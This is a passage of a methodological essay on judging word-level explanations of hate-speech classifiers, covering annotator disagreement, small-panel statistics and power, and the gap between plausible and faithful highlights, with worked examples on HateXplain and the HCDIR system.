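Annotators can mark the same words and still disagree about how to label the post. In HateXplain, three annotators labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", and Muhumuza and colleagues found that they did not all agree on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the annotators were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

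Muhumuza and colleagues used the marked words to check whether careless reading could explain these disagreements over labels. If it did, annotators who chose different labels should overlap less than annotators who chose the same one. They overlapped about equally, by 0.586 and 0.568 on average, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.77). Among the pairs with different labels, 58% had a Jaccard index of at least 0.5. This fits the team's view that the annotators had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

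But the test can't rule out carelessness. Slurs stand out, so even someone who misread the sentence would probably mark them, and there is still the earlier doubt about whose label the annotators were justifying. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators, a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

Individual posts can also show the opposite pattern. In the post about immigration, the two annotators who chose "hateful" overlap by 0.83. The third, who chose "offensive", overlaps with them by 0.56 and 0.44, and was the only one to mark "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". This person may have read the post mainly as an insult to political opponents, though the marks alone can't confirm it.

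High overlap in words is therefore weak evidence that annotators agree about what a sentence does. Disagreement over whether a post is hateful or offensive matters less for HCDIR, because its main Hindi data put both in one class. But its students could still have disagreed about whether a sentence was hateful at all, and the three words each student listed would not reveal that.

### Whose picks the model resembles

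An average over annotators can also hide that a model resembles some people more than others. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested this in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, using film and customer reviews and common-sense questions, not hate speech. They recruited people from six groups, which combined two age bands (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and white). After exclusions, 744 people remained. Each chose labels or answers for about ten texts and marked the words that supported each choice.

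People who choose different labels are likely to mark different words, so the researchers compared rationales only for texts that all six groups had given the same label. This left between 152 and 209 texts per data set. They then extracted rationales from 16 transformer models using two explanation methods, one that follows attention through the layers and one that passes credit back from the output to the input words.

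On the reviews, the models' rationales generally matched those of older and white annotators best, although in the film reviews young white annotators had a higher median match than older ones. On the common-sense questions, the match differed little between groups. Across all 16 models, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged a modest 0.054. A model's agreement with a group's labels did not predict its agreement with that group's rationales, so a team that checked only accuracy could have missed the difference.

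White annotators' rationales overlapped most with everyone else's on average, while those of young Black annotators generally overlapped least, especially on the reviews. This may explain part of the models' pattern, because a model that picks widely chosen words will overlap most with the people whose choices are most common. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that age differences in language use, reflected in the training data, also play a part.

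Only one person from each group annotated each text, so the data can't show whether two people from the same group would overlap more than two people from different groups. The data also don't show how large the gaps would be for hate speech, where they could be larger because knowledge of a slur or a coded phrase varies between communities.

A hate-speech check with enough annotators should therefore compare the model's overlap with each group to the overlap within that group. Omar and colleagues propose the same for their label test, because a model can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller group in it. The HCDIR students came from different departments, but the paper doesn't report their age, gender, caste or religion, any of which might affect how they read insults aimed at a community.

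### Voting disagreement away or keeping it

Researchers who regard disagreement as error merge the annotators' marks, usually by majority vote, so that one person's mistake has little effect. Evidence suggests that mistakes are common, at least in labels. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that appeared to get 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts wrong. Two researchers with experience in hate-speech detection reviewed these cases and judged 335 of them problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained insults aimed at a group, and some labelled "hateful" had no clear target.

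But the two researchers reviewed only posts on which the model and the label disagreed, so they could not find errors that the model had learned to repeat. Their judgements are also opinions about a boundary that the original annotators disputed. Similarly, the extra guidance that brought Rehman and colleagues their improvement may have removed misunderstandings, or it may have taught people to suppress a reasonable difference of opinion.

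The opposite view is that much of the disagreement is real variation, which a majority vote discards. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that a majority label presents a contested judgement as a fact. They trained a BERT classifier on such labels, and it was right on about 80% of posts where annotators were unanimous but only 58% of those where they disagreed. Training on the proportion of votes for each label left the gap unchanged, and giving the model a separate output for each annotator widened it. These results support the claim that disputed posts are different, but they don't show that keeping the votes solves the problem. Scoring against a single correct label is also a harsh test for a method meant to represent several opinions.

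When each annotator marks a sentence only once, it is hard to separate error from real differences between annotators. Researchers could ask the same people to mark some sentences again after a few weeks. If annotators overlap with their own earlier picks by 0.9 and with each other by 0.5, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between them. If they overlap with their own earlier picks by only 0.55, most of the disagreement is noise, and no model could be expected to match an individual much more closely than that.

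### Graded rationales

A graded rationale preserves the variation in annotators' word picks by giving each word a weight instead of a yes or no. The weight can be the share of annotators who marked the word, as in the averaged marks that Mathew and colleagues used. In the immigration post, "immigration" gets 1 because all three annotators marked it, "illegal" gets 2/3 and "idiot" gets 1/3. A majority vote would count "immigration" and "illegal" equally and drop "idiot".

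Muscato and colleagues compared graded and majority rationales in 2026. The table shows results for SRA, a method that trains a model's attention to follow the human marks. It includes the better-performing of two graded versions, which also learned from the proportions of votes for each label. The last column is the distance between the model's label probabilities and the annotators' votes, so lower is better there.

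| Data set | Training marks | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Distance from label votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.180 |
| HateXplain | Graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.120 |
| HateBRXplain | Majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.061 |
| HateBRXplain | Graded | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.048 |

Graded training brought the label probabilities closer to the votes on both data sets. It also improved two of the three measures of word overlap on HateXplain, but it made all three worse on HateBRXplain, where IoU-F1 fell by 0.287. This may be because the two experts who marked HateBRXplain agreed more, which left less variation to keep, and because two people can produce only the weights 0, 1/2 and 1.

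The training formula also mattered. The other graded version of SRA scored only 0.372 in IoU-F1 on HateXplain and 0.105 on HateBRXplain. A different training method, MRP, first teaches a model to predict hidden rationale marks. With MRP, one graded version raised IoU-F1 on HateXplain from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. The team used one random seed, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. Its general conclusion that softer representations do better is too broad for these results.

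On the immigration post, the majority-trained SRA model picked six words, exactly those that at least two annotators had marked, and its average Jaccard index with the three annotators is 0.80. The graded model picked all nine words that anyone had marked, including "idiot", and averages 0.70. Muscato and colleagues present the longer list as better at capturing the diversity of the annotators' rationales, but those nine words are all the content words in the post, so a program that only skipped words like "the" and "are" would have highlighted the same ones.

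## What three annotators and forty sentences can establish

HCDIR's index of 0.5 comes from forty sentences and three student annotators. Different sentences or different annotators could have given a different index, and adding sentences reduces only the error from the choice of sentences.

### The error from forty sentences

The more the index varies from sentence to sentence, the less certain its average is. The forty individual scores are unpublished, so suppose that 4 sentences score 0, 10 score 0.2, 16 score 0.5 and 10 score 1. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the mean, is 0.34. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of 0.053, which is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the mean of all the sentences the sample represents.

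*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60. If researchers repeated the check many times with new sentences, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true mean for these annotators.

Scores with the same mean but a different spread give a different interval. If the model matched all three words in half the sentences and none in the other half, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.66, the widest possible for forty sentences with a mean of 0.5. If the model matched exactly two words in every sentence, the standard deviation would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point. That is too narrow, because another forty sentences would surely include a few with one match or three. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas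 for samples smaller than a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve.) The problem is minor for the invented scores, which are fairly evenly spread around 0.5.

An interval from 0.40 to 0.60 rules out random picking, unless the sentences are very short, but it is too wide to show that the model performs "similarly to humans". If the students overlapped with one another by 0.6, the model could match them or score as much as 0.2 lower. Narrowing the margin from 0.10 to 0.05 would take about 170 sentences, because halving a margin requires four times as many.

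### The error from three annotators

That interval describes what would happen if the same three students marked other sentences, so it doesn't by itself support a claim about "humans", which also covers people who never took part.

Suppose the model's average index is 0.4 with the first student, 0.5 with the second and 0.6 with the third. The standard deviation is 0.1, and dividing it by the square root of 3 gives a standard error of 0.058, only slightly larger than the one for sentences. But three people are too few to show reliably how much people in general differ, since they may happen to be unusually alike. Statisticians therefore use a multiplier larger than 1.96. Once the mean is fixed, only two of the three scores can vary freely, which gives two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.30. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

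Adding sentences would not narrow the interval. If each student marked ten thousand sentences, the three scores would be almost exact, but they would still come from only three people. Adding people narrows the interval a great deal at first. In the table, the mean stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation at 0.1.

| Annotators | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
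| 5 | 2.78 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 43 | 2.02 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Two more students would have halved the width of the interval. The last row matches the size of Gaze4Hate, a 2024 eye-tracking study by Alacam and others in which 43 participants clicked the words they considered relevant.

A popular alternative to the formula is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the mean varies. With three annotators it gives a range of 0.40 to 0.60, which is misleadingly narrow because no resample can have a mean below the lowest annotator's score or above the highest. Other standard corrections also need more annotators. *GYROval* (2026), which evaluates the cultural values of language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups for one widely used method, and each annotator here would count as one group.

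All these calculations treat the annotators as a random sample of the people the claim is about, which three graduate students are not if the claim is about Hindi readers. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that a significance test estimates sampling error and does not account for a biased sample. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore applies, at best, to students much like these.

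### Why 120 judgements are not 120 observations

Three students marking forty sentences produce 120 scores, but these scores are not independent. A sentence with three obvious insults raises every student's score, and a student who tends to choose the same words as the model scores high across sentences. The usual formula assumes independence, so the standard error of 0.031 and the interval from 0.44 to 0.56 that it gives for 120 scores are not reliable.

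The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* attributes to Kish, shows how much such grouping matters:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of scores in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. The result is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. Suppose scores for the same sentence have a correlation of 0.56 and scores from the same student a correlation of 0.09, which fits the student averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

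- Grouping by sentence gives 1 + 0.56 × 2, or 2.1.
- Grouping by student gives 1 + 0.09 × 39, or 4.5.

The correlation between scores from the same student is the weaker of the two, but it increases the variance of the mean score more because each student contributes forty scores and each sentence only three. Together, the two kinds of grouping multiply that variance by 1 + 1.1 + 3.5, or 5.6. The 120 scores therefore give about the same precision as 21 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.07 instead of 0.03.

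Corrections of this size also occur in real data. Miller examined a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Miller advises averaging repeated answers to the same question first. Averaging the three students' scores for each sentence would account for the grouping by sentence, but not by student.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied the effect of ignoring which person gave which rating. They used real human ratings to simulate two models, one that imitated the raters and one with 30% of its answers scrambled, and checked how many ratings they needed to tell the two apart. One data set contained comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. When they ignored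 the batches in the simulation, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. They needed 2,500 when they kept the batches together.

### Comparing two explanation methods

A team might also use the forty sentences to choose between two explanation methods, such as integrated gradients and LIME. Miller recommends a paired comparison, in which the team subtracts one method's score from the other's on each sentence and analyses the differences. This removes much of the variation between easy and hard sentences.

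Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard error of their average over forty sentences is then 0.055, and the average has to reach about 0.11 to be significant. The test would detect a true difference of 0.11 only about half the time, because the sample average falls below the true value about as often as above it. The probability of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

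| True difference in the Jaccard index | Power with 40 sentences | Sentences needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 386 |
| 0.10 | 42% | 98 |
| 0.15 | 75% | 45 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 26 |

With forty sentences, the team can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more. A gain of 0.15 is large. If the model and the annotators each pick three words per sentence, a method would have to go from two matches to three in twelve of the forty sentences. The team would probably miss a smaller improvement, which could still be worth having.

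Low power also exaggerates the differences that a team finds. If the true difference is 0.05, a sample must show a difference of 0.11 or more to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that this exaggeration can distort a whole literature if researchers publish only their significant results.

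Card and colleagues also surveyed human evaluations at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2019. They found 117 comparisons in 41 papers where people rated a new system and an older one on a scale. Of the experiments, 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer. Their simulations suggest that three workers and 100 items usually provide too little power unless the true difference is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They studied ratings of generated text, so the 0.2 figure doesn't transfer exactly to word picks. But the simulations account for differences between raters, which the table above leaves out, and use more than twice as many items as HCDIR did.

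A team can estimate power by simulation before collecting any data. It chooses plausible values for the true difference and the variation, generates thousands of simulated data sets, runs its planned test on each and counts how often the test finds the difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates this for answers that are either right or wrong. For the Jaccard index, a team would have to write its own simulation, using only the scores possible with its number of picks.

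### More people or more sentences

A team that can collect 120 marked sentences can divide the work in several ways. The standard errors below use the same standard deviation and correlations as before.

| Design | Different sentences | Annotators per sentence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people mark the same 40 sentences | 40 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 12 people mark the same 10 sentences | 10 | 12 | 0.09 |
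| 12 people mark 10 sentences each, in overlapping sets | 60 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 12 people mark 10 different sentences each | 120 | 1 | 0.04 |

The last design gives the most precise average, but it can't measure overlap between annotators because no two people mark the same sentence. The third design is almost as precise and yields sixty pairs of annotators to compare. It would have suited HCDIR better than the actual design and required the same number of markings, although recruiting and instructing twelve people takes more work than recruiting and instructing three.

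A large panel can't make up for a small number of sentences. If 43 people marked HCDIR's forty sentences, the standard error would fall only to 0.04, even though the team would collect 1,720 markings. The remaining error would come almost entirely from the sentences. A panel as large as Gaze4Hate's is more useful for studying how people differ. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, a follow-up to that study, Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues use annotators' confidence ratings to separate differences of opinion from uncertainty. Annotators on a small panel could also rate their confidence with little extra effort.

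Published research appears to conflict on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item, though two papers favour more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. In the simulations in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budgets tested, significantly at 14. The paper limits this finding to its own data sets.

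Homan and colleagues often found the opposite. They simulated ratings based on real data, including tweets rated for offensiveness, and tested how reliably people's ratings could distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. Even five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When they measured how far each model was from the average human rating, using a fixed budget to collect up to 100 ratings per item could work better than adding items. When they only counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more, because small changes in the average rating seldom change which model is closer.

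In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended this work to data with separate categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For every data set they tested, 1,000 annotations or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient number almost always included more than ten annotations per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority, while more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion.

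None of these studies measured which words annotators pick, but the same reasoning suggests using many sentences with two annotators each to estimate an average Jaccard index, and more annotators per sentence to build a graded rationale. With three annotators, a word in a graded rationale can have only four weights, so the rationale gives little indication of how a larger group would divide.

### Sentences chosen by the model's own output

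All the intervals also assume a random sample of sentences, but HCDIR's sample includes only sentences in which the method detected at most three hate words. This probably raised the method's score, because it often misses words in sentences with many insults.

Suppose 60% of hateful posts pass the filter, and the index averages 0.5 in those posts and 0.3 in the rest. The average for all hateful posts is then 0.42. With forty filtered sentences, the interval of 0.40 to 0.60 happens to include that value. With a thousand, the interval would narrow to 0.48 to 0.52 and exclude it. A larger filtered sample would therefore make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

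Some of the lower score in long, abusive sentences would come from the three-word limit. If a sentence contains six equally offensive insults, and an annotator and the model each pick three at random, their Jaccard index averages 0.37, although neither has picked a harmless word. A team that includes such sentences should let people mark every hateful word instead of three.

The classifier also filters the sample, because HCDIR highlights words only in comments it has labelled hateful. The annotators never see the hateful comments it misclassifies as harmless. If the classifier tends to miss insinuations, the sample will contain too many open insults, which are easier to match.

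Filtering by model output also complicates comparisons between methods. If each method were tested on the sentences in which it detected three or fewer hate words, the methods would be tested on different sentences, and a paired comparison would be impossible. Researchers can avoid these problems by drawing sentences at random from posts that people have labelled hateful, before running any model. If they want only sentences with few hate words, a person can count them.

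### The case for a small panel

Singh and colleagues defend their small evaluation by arguing that human evaluation takes a lot of time and effort, and that a well-designed one on a small sample can confirm a model's accuracy in real use. Three people and forty sentences are too few to support the second claim, but a small panel can still be a reasonable choice.

One reason to use few annotators is money. *Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many annotations per item but acknowledges that this is hard for research groups with limited funding. It suggests that such groups can also learn from existing data. For instance, a team working on Hindi could now test its model's highlights on the posts that Rehman and colleagues annotated, and keep its own annotators for questions those data can't answer. Another reason is that smaller languages may have so few qualified annotators that a team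 must choose between using three and using none.

Training can make a small panel more precise. If three trained annotators scored 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53 against the model, the interval for similarly trained people would be 0.43 to 0.57, about as narrow as the interval for ten annotators in the earlier table.

Some evidence also supports using three annotators. Omar and colleagues found that larger panels improved their test of language-model judges only modestly, and that panels of three made the most efficient use of annotations. But their test is designed for data in which each person labels only a few items, so the three can be different people for each item. Their finding therefore doesn't show that three people are enough for a whole study.

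A small study also exposes fewer people to abuse. HCDIR's design required 120 readings of hateful sentences, forty per student. Dividing the same 120 readings among twelve people would reduce each person's share to ten but expose four times as many people. Which is better depends on whether the harm comes mainly from long exposure or from any exposure at all.

Small panels are most useful as a first check, before a team pays for a larger study. A random sample of forty sentences has a 98.5% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one sentence in ten, but a 33% chance if the fault affects one in a hundred. Three printed examples are enough to show that HCDIR sometimes highlights function words, and the team could have filtered those words out before asking anyone else to mark a sentence.

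## Agreement with people and truth to the model

Adding annotators would make HCDIR's index more precise but could never show which words the classifier used. If the system's picks matched people's picks as closely as people's match one another, over thousands of sentences, a moderator could expect the highlights to look sensible. To treat the highlights as the reason for a verdict, the moderator would also have to accept the fifth premise, that overlap with people's picks shows an explanation is good.

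### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that "good" can refer to: plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its verdict). An explanation can have either property without the other. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.)

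They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility. To judge whether a highlight is faithful, a person would have to know how the model made its decision, and someone who knew that wouldn't need the highlight. Comparing highlights with the words annotators chose has the same limitation, because those words show what the model should have relied on. An explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a harmless post as hateful, annotators have no hateful words to mark, but something in the post still led to that label.

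Jacovi and Goldberg consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's real reasons. The judge may then trust the prediction more than is justified.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times, even though the highlights are unrelated to its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third property, separate from agreement with people and truth to the model.

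The words annotators highlight are also only the reasons they give, which may differ from the causes of their own judgement, let alone the model's. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that experimenters had secretly switched. An annotator who marks "vermin" may likewise have reacted to something else in the sentence.

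### A classifier that reacts to "girls"

A classifier trained on posts in which the word "girls" mostly appeared in abuse might learn to label every sentence containing "girls" as hateful and ignore all other words. It might give "Those girls next door are filthy vermin" a 0.95 probability of being hateful. That label would be correct, but the classifier would also label "Those girls next door are lovely" as hateful.

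Suppose annotators mark "filthy" and "vermin" in a post, but the classifier relied on the word "girls". An accurate highlighter shows "girls" and gets a Jaccard index of 0. An inaccurate one that highlights the rudest words in any sentence shows "filthy" and "vermin" and scores 1. A moderator who sees "girls" highlighted has a reason to investigate the classifier, while one who sees the two insults will probably trust it until it removes a friendly post that mentions girls.

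In the third Hindi sentence printed in the HCDIR paper, the model's picks included "girls" and the human picks did not, which lowered the index. The index falls by the same amount whether the explanation method highlighted the word by mistake or correctly revealed that the classifier treats mentions of girls as a sign of hate.

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) produced a similar effect with pictures of handwritten digits. They used a linear classifier, so they could read off exactly how much each pixel added to each digit's score. They checked whether the pixel that contributed most lay inside a box around the digit, as a person would expect, and it did in every picture. They then changed the classifier so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed most to the score for every digit. All ten scores rose equally, so the classifier's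 decisions didn't change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. Agreement with the boxes fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact both times.

The experiment shows that agreement with people can fall sharply because the model has changed, even when the explanation is just as accurate. An explanation of why the classifier chose a 7 over a 1 could still reasonably leave out the corner, since a pixel that raises all ten scores equally doesn't explain that choice. Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch with human expectations should count against the model, not the explanation. That conclusion is premature when nobody knows whether the explanation is faithful, as with HCDIR's highlights, because the explanation method could also be at fault.

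### What a low or high index can mean

A low index has at least four possible causes, and a high one has at least three. Each cause produces different evidence, which researchers can look for with further tests.

| Index | Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The classifier relies on words that people consider irrelevant | Its confidence falls sharply when researchers remove the highlighted words |
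| Low | The highlights miss the words that the classifier used | Its confidence barely changes when researchers remove the highlighted words |
| Low | The annotators answered a different question | The index rises when a second group gets different instructions |
| Low | The two sets differ in size | The index is close to the maximum that the sizes allow |
| High | The classifier relies on the words that people mark | Its confidence falls when researchers remove those words, and much less when they remove others |
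| High | The highlighter shows rude words whatever the classifier used | It shows the same words for a classifier that ignores insults |
| High | Short sentences or obvious insults make overlap easy | Random picks or a word list score about as well |

The first two causes of a low index require different repairs. If the classifier relies on "girls", the team needs to retrain it but can keep the highlighter. If the highlights are wrong, the team needs a new highlighter, and the classifier may be fine. HCDIR's index of 0.5 is neither clearly low nor clearly high, so any of the seven causes, or several together, could have contributed to it.

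To test the highlighter on a classifier that ignores insults, a team can build one on purpose. It could train a classifier to react only to "girls" and check whether the highlighter finds that word. Because the team knows what the classifier does, this test avoids the difficulty Sundararajan and colleagues described of telling a model's errors from those of the explanation method. However, a highlighter may find one planted word easily and still fail on a classifier that combines hundreds of weak cues.

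### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Removing words from the text can test faithfulness without any annotators. DeYoung and colleagues, who warn that agreement with human rationales doesn't establish what a model relied on, define two measures of this kind:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of highlighted words, and m is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chose for the full text. Comprehensiveness is how far confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far confidence falls when only the highlighted words remain, so a low value is good.

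In the "girls" example, the confidence for the full sentence is 0.95. Suppose the classifier gives the following probabilities for the shortened versions.

| Highlighted words | Jaccard index | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| girls | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| filthy, vermin | 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.87 |

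Both measures favour the accurate highlighter, while the Jaccard index favours the inaccurate one.

Researchers need both measures because an incomplete highlight can score well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose a sentence contains two insults, and either is enough for the model to classify it as hateful. A highlight with only one of them has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because the other insult keeps the model's confidence high when the highlighted one is removed. Now suppose two words are hateful only in combination. A highlight with only one of them has good comprehensiveness, because removing either word changes the classification, but poor sufficiency, because the word has no effect alone.

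Highlighting the whole text gives excellent scores on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between highlights of similar length. Sufficiency can be negative, which means the model is more confident in its prediction when given only the highlighted words than when given the whole text. Mathew and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.082 for CNN-GRU on HateXplain.

The size of the fall also depends on how the model treats an empty text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) give the example of a friendly Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which annotators had marked no personal attack. The model also labels an empty text "no attack", so an empty rationale appears almost perfectly sufficient. To correct for this, they divide comprehensiveness by the fall in confidence when the whole text is removed. If the "girls"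 classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.05, removing the whole text lowers its confidence by 0.90, and the corrected comprehensiveness of "girls" is 0.85/0.90, or 0.94. They correct sufficiency in a similar way, and empty rationales then lose most of their apparent advantage.

Singh and colleagues could have run such a test without recruiting anyone. Their system already blanks out the highlighted words before it rewrites a comment, so they would only have needed to rerun the classifier on the blanked sentences.

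### The problem of broken sentences

The main objection to these measures is that removing words creates unnatural text. Without "Send", "back" and "vermin", the Veltrans sentence becomes "the Veltrans they are". A classifier trained on complete posts has had little training on text like this. Its confidence may fall because the hateful words are gone or because the remaining text makes no sense, and the measures don't distinguish between the two causes.

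Wang and Wang tested Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method, on the image classifier VGG-16. They blacked out pixels in order of importance according to Grad-CAM and compared the effect with blacking out pixels at random. The random order reduced the classifier's performance faster, probably because scattered black pixels damage every part of a picture, while Grad-CAM's picks are clustered in one area. Taken at face value, the result would make random highlights the better explanation.

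To avoid leaving gaps in the text, Rehman and colleagues replace the top five tokens with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, which keeps the other words in position. BERT-type models are initially trained on text containing this placeholder, so masked text resembles their training data more closely than text with gaps does. Muscato and colleagues also use "soft" versions of both measures, which weaken each word's embedding in proportion to its importance instead of removing the word.

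Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, on texts cut down to the words that people had marked, then tested it on other texts cut in the same way. On four of six datasets, this model was more accurate than a RoBERTa trained on full texts and tested on cut ones. So part of the problem with cut texts is that models aren't used to them. But training on cut texts creates a new model, so its accuracy shows how much information the marked words contain, not whether the original model used them.

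A simpler precaution is to remove the same number of randomly chosen words and compare the fall in confidence with the fall from removing the highlighted words. Broken grammar affects both, so a much larger fall for the highlighted words is better evidence that they mattered. Replacing words instead of removing them can avoid broken grammar. If changing "girls" to "boys" in "Those girls next door are filthy vermin" lowers the probability to 0.10, the model was clearly relying on "girls". However, somebody has to choose the replacement, and a different choice might give a different result.

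Developers can also inflate the scores. *Goodhart's law* is the maxim that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this for comprehensiveness. On a dataset of medical trial reports, an added algorithm raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing how well the model classified the reports. It also raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, so the choice of words can't have caused the increase. A high score is therefore more trustworthy when the developers didn't design the system to achieve it.

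The tests can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. An explanation simplifies the model, so a researcher who looks for inputs it gets wrong will find some. For hate speech, a team could report comprehensiveness separately for open insults and for insinuations, where highlights are more likely to fail.

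### Hate-speech classifiers that score well on one and badly on the other

Mathew and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness for ten combinations of a classifier and a highlighting method. BERT-HateXplain, a BERT model trained partly on human rationales, had the best comprehensiveness when paired with LIME, at 0.500. That combination also had the lowest IoU-F1, at 0.112. The best IoU-F1, 0.222, came from the attention weights of BiRNN-HateXplain, an older type of network also trained on human rationales, but its comprehensiveness was the second lowest, at 0.281.

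The contrast depends partly on how plausibility is measured. BERT-HateXplain with LIME ranked last of the ten combinations on IoU-F1 but fourth on token F1. Across all ten, comprehensiveness has a correlation of −0.83 with IoU-F1 and 0.29 with token F1, calculated from the published results. More plausible highlights therefore appear less faithful under IoU-F1 but slightly more faithful under token F1.

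Different classifiers are also hard to compare, because BERT may lose confidence more readily than an older network when words are removed, whatever the quality of the highlights. It is safer to compare two highlighting methods on the same classifier.

| Classifier | Highlights from | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN-HateXplain | Attention | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
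| BiRNN-HateXplain | LIME | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT-HateXplain | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

For BiRNN-HateXplain, attention is better on all three measures of plausibility, and LIME is better on both measures of faithfulness. Both methods explain the same classifier on the same posts, so this is the clearest sign in the data that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. A likely cause is that training pushed this network's attention towards the words that people had marked. For BERT-HateXplain, LIME is better on both measures of faithfulness and on two of the three measures of plausibility, so the two properties mostly go together.

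In 2026, Muscato and colleagues correlated such measures across about ten training set-ups on each of two datasets. AUPRC, a plausibility measure, had a correlation of −0.28 with soft comprehensiveness, a faithfulness measure, on HateXplain and −0.12 on the Portuguese comments of HateBRXplain. With ten set-ups, a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that plausible models are less faithful, but they also don't support using plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness.

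The ordinary versions of the measures give less consistent results. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between IoU-F1 and comprehensiveness is about −0.11 on HateXplain but 0.77 on HateBRXplain. The second figure drops to 0.54 without one set-up that did very well on both measures. On data like HateBRXplain's Portuguese comments, overlap with people's highlights might be a rough guide to faithfulness, but a team would have to measure both to know whether that holds for its own data.

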